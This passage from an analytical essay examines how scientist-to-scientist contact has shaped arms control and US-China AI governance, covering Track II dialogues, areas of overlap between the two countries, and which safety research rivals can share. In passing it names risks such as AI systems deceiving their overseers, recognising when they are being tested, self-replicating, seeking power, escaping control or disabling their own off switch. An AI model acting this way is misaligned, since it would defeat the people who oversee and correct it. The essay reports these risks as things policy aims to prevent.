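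This sequence fits Adler's account, but it does not prove that Soviet leaders had changed their minds. They could have signed the treaty without accepting the theory, because the US Senate had voted narrowly in 1969 to go ahead with a missile defence system and they had reason to fear that it would be better than their own. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet sources to argue that scientists' contacts did influence Moscow, but he also found that their influence depended heavily on whether the leadership would listen.

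Scientists' influence is easier to trace in the test ban negotiations. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, known as "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspectors on Soviet territory. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the two countries still failed to agree on banning underground tests.

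Informal contact even did some harm in those negotiations. Soviet officials came away from private conversations with Americans, including Kennedy's science adviser, believing that Washington would accept two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to offer that number and felt deceived when the Americans asked for more. People who meet unofficially can speak freely because they do not bind their governments, but the other side may not know which remarks to take seriously.

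The best example of a small exchange that grew began much later, in 1986, when American scientists working with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. That work helped them agree on better monitoring for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and they ratified the treaty in 1990. By then Gorbachev was in power and relations were improving quickly, so the scientists gave willing governments a method they could use, but there is much less evidence that they created that willingness.

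### American and Chinese scientists on AI

American and Chinese experts began meeting about AI well before their governments did. Most of these meetings are Track II dialogues, meaning talks between people who do not represent their governments. The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to CISS, the dialogue has held 14 rounds since October 2019. Its participants wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

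The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, are more technical. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group first met near Oxford in 2023 and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five "red lines" for AI. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive the people overseeing them.

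Singapore's government has brought together a wider group. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributors agreed on what researchers should study, such as how to test a model that can tell it is being tested and how to report serious cyber incidents involving AI. They took part as individuals, and the document describes itself as "not a policy document".

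This research contact continued while official relations were bad. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay, attributes this partly to funding from private foundations, which covers much of the work and does not end when the president changes. Personal networks also help, because if one dialogue closed, many of the same people would still know each other through another.

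The same history is evidence against the strongest claims for expert contact. The Venice and Shanghai dialogues and the first Singapore meeting all took place during the two years when the governments held no official AI talks. These meetings did not bring officials back to the talks, which resumed after a trade truce and the appearance of Mythos. The student essay, written before the talks resumed, predicted that there might be no bilateral framework for AI cooperation under Trump.

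### What reached the governments

Some Chinese participants in these meetings went on to roles in government-backed institutions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. Both also sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 includes dangers close to two of the Beijing red lines, those on self-improvement and deception. But researchers around the world had been publishing about those dangers for years, so the framework's drafters could have learned about them without any dialogue.

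The American side has fewer official links. The listed 2026 Singapore contributors include staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a Chinese ministry, and officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but nobody from a US government agency. The US government also declined to sign the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio, although it had commented on drafts. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures newsletter, 2026) quotes Bengio calling the refusal "largely symbolic".

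China Focus argues that Americans who attend Track II talks and Americans who advise Congress on AI mostly belong to separate professional circles. For example, there is no procedure for bringing the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary into the American standards agency's work. Chinese experts are closer to their government, so officials are more likely to listen to them, but foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether the views they express are their own. The same was true of Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences.

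The Brookings-Tsinghua Track II group may have helped Chinese officials understand or feel comfortable with the idea behind the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. The statement is the success most easily credited to Track II, because the group had been discussing AI and international security for five years and two of its American participants published advice for official talks a month before the Geneva meeting. However, Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold those talks, and the United States had made the same promise about its own nuclear weapons in 2022.

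*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recommended that officials discuss keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. Treasury officials named the same subject before the 2026 Beijing summit, according to *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan). Mythos is a simpler explanation for their choice than the 2025 paper, since it made the danger obvious to people who had never read about it.

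Expert advice changes policy only if governments are able and willing to act on it. Asia Society argues that without capable agencies, an agreement between presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS says that experts have already worked through many of the technical questions that officials now face, and that the main obstacle is political. If so, more meetings among scientists would help less than a change in what the two governments are willing to do.

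### What the two countries already agree on

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to know which subjects officials could discuss most productively. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards and company papers. Researchers who read both languages picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of rule they discussed. They then rated the overlap between the two countries' views as strong, moderate or weak.

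| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, officials and experts together |
| Moderate | Bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including deliberate attacks on models; outside audits; registration; labelling AI-made content |
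| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on chips and data |

China and the United States overlapped most on ordinary product safety. On dangers that could justify a security agreement, they often used similar words for different concerns. Chinese evaluators tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but they treated such information as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what that person could already find online. A committee drafting a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version and removed the reference from a later one. Some Chinese documents mentioned AI escaping human control, but American ones discussed it far more.

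These findings are now dated. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, and the paper relies heavily on a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. China has since written more about loss of control, including in its latest safety framework. The researchers also warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most useful. For example, two governments might easily agree that AI should be reliable but learn almost nothing from discussing it.

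The two countries have moved closer on incident reporting without negotiating. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, and suggested that Americans could learn from China's experience. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, points out in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* that California now requires developers to report critical safety incidents and that New York's law gives them about 72 hours to do so. These state laws do not commit the federal government, but officials on both sides could compare existing rules.

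### What rivals can safely share

The main drawback of technical cooperation is that a method for making AI safer can also make it more useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at doing what its users want. Developers can use it equally well to teach a model American political values or those of the Chinese Communist Party.

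Other safety work can improve AI capabilities less directly. A test that measures how well a model attacks computer networks also gives developers a score to improve. Research into how models work internally has occasionally given developers ideas for more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough chips. RAND adds that better safety measures, which it calls "seatbelts and brakes", might encourage Chinese organisations to move faster. An army that found AI more reliable would probably use it in more weapons.

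*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by whether working together on each would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | What the two sides would do | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to prove a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | Revealing details of chips or data centres; a hidden flaw that lets a rival cheat | Easier |
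| Protocols | Write shared definitions and procedures, such as what counts as an incident | One country shaping the rules to suit its companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Share computers or testing software | Misuse of the computers; tampering | Harder |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Teaching a rival how to get more out of its models | Harder |

The danger in the last row is easy to underestimate. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, because a weak test would miss a dangerous ability, and the methods they use can also improve commercial products. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues still think rivals could cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model makes false statements.

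This complicates the plan of Singer, one of the paper's co-authors, to begin with tests for the most extreme risks, where the shared danger is greatest but so is the risk of leaks. Research on verification looks like a better first project. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing verification designs and paying people to find flaws in them, so that neither side can hide one.

RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical subjects. It prefers exchanges on incident reporting, risk management methods and the experience of running a safety institute. Casper and Mindermann, by contrast, say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn come "at little to no competitive cost". That seems right for agreeing on a list of priorities but too optimistic for sharing research on some of the methods listed.

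Secrecy also has limits. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that a delay of even a few months could matter. However, the method RAND uses as its example could not be kept secret, because American researchers had published the basic technique by 2017. Chinese developers use it too.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Washington helped its main enemy because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Bucknall and colleagues point out that early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

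The United States also had reasons to share the locks with China and Pakistan, but RAND says a lack of earlier contact between experts helped prevent it. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to ready for use if it had better locks. RAND concludes that talking to Chinese AI experts now could make it possible to help them in an emergency.

The conclusion is sensible, but three countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Later locks were more complicated and built more deeply into the weapon, so sharing them would have revealed more. The United States also feared Soviet weapons far more than Pakistani ones. Any of these differences might explain the outcome just as well as the lack of earlier contact does.

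AI safety methods probably resemble the later locks more than the early ones. A government could describe a general principle, such as making sure an AI agent cannot disable its own off switch, without revealing much. But applying that principle to a particular model could require access to the model itself.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held an exchange in the 1990s on how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. It ended when American politicians accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs, accusations that a congressional committee published in 1999. The scandal set the cooperation back for years, but the two countries found it useful enough to revive, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing that the United States had helped to build. Members of Congress could attack an AI exchange in the same way, even if nobody at the meetings stole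 anything.

A RAND framework from May 2026 treats contact as a way to prepare for conditions that do not yet exist. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), it assumes that the United States benefits from keeping its options for working with China open, and proposes five lines of effort to do so. This is a more modest case for contact than Mitrany's. Experts could spend years preparing inspection methods and emergency procedures without improving relations, and the work would still be useful if a serious accident suddenly made both governments want an agreement.

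### Students and cultural exchange

Wright's "organic transparency" would need much broader contact than meetings among specialists. Researchers have found that time abroad can change how individuals see another country, but showing that it changes what rival governments do is much harder.

Calvert Jones tested part of the idea in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014). She compared American students who had just returned from time abroad with others who were about to leave. The returning students did not feel a stronger sense of community with the country they had visited, and they felt more attached to the United States, but they saw the other country as less of a threat. This gives Wright's argument some support, since fear matters more to it than affection. However, the study was not specifically about rivals, and it measured students' opinions, not government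 policy.

Contact can also backfire. In *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (2020), Yingjie Fan and colleagues ran an experiment with Chinese students in the United States. Students who read racist comments about Chinese people became more supportive of authoritarian rule in China, while those who read non-racist criticism of the Chinese government did not. The effect of contact may therefore depend more on how visitors are treated than on how many come.

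More contact between Americans and Chinese has not been enough to keep relations between their governments from worsening. The number of Chinese students in the United States rose from about 128,000 in the 2009–10 academic year to about 372,000 ten years later, according to the Institute of International Education. Over the same decade, the two countries began a trade war and came to treat each other as rivals. AI researchers were also in close contact. Bucknall and colleagues found that by 2017 China had overtaken Britain as the country where American AI safety researchers had the most foreign co-authors. Relations might have deteriorated even faster without all this contact, but there is no comparable case to test that against.

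Supporters of exchanges often mention Alexander Yakovlev, who studied at Columbia University in 1958 under the first Soviet-American exchange agreement and later became one of the main architects of Gorbachev's reforms. Another Soviet student in the same small group, Oleg Kalugin, was working for the KGB and later became one of its generals. Even if Columbia changed Yakovlev's mind, he took about 27 years to reach a position where he could change Soviet policy.
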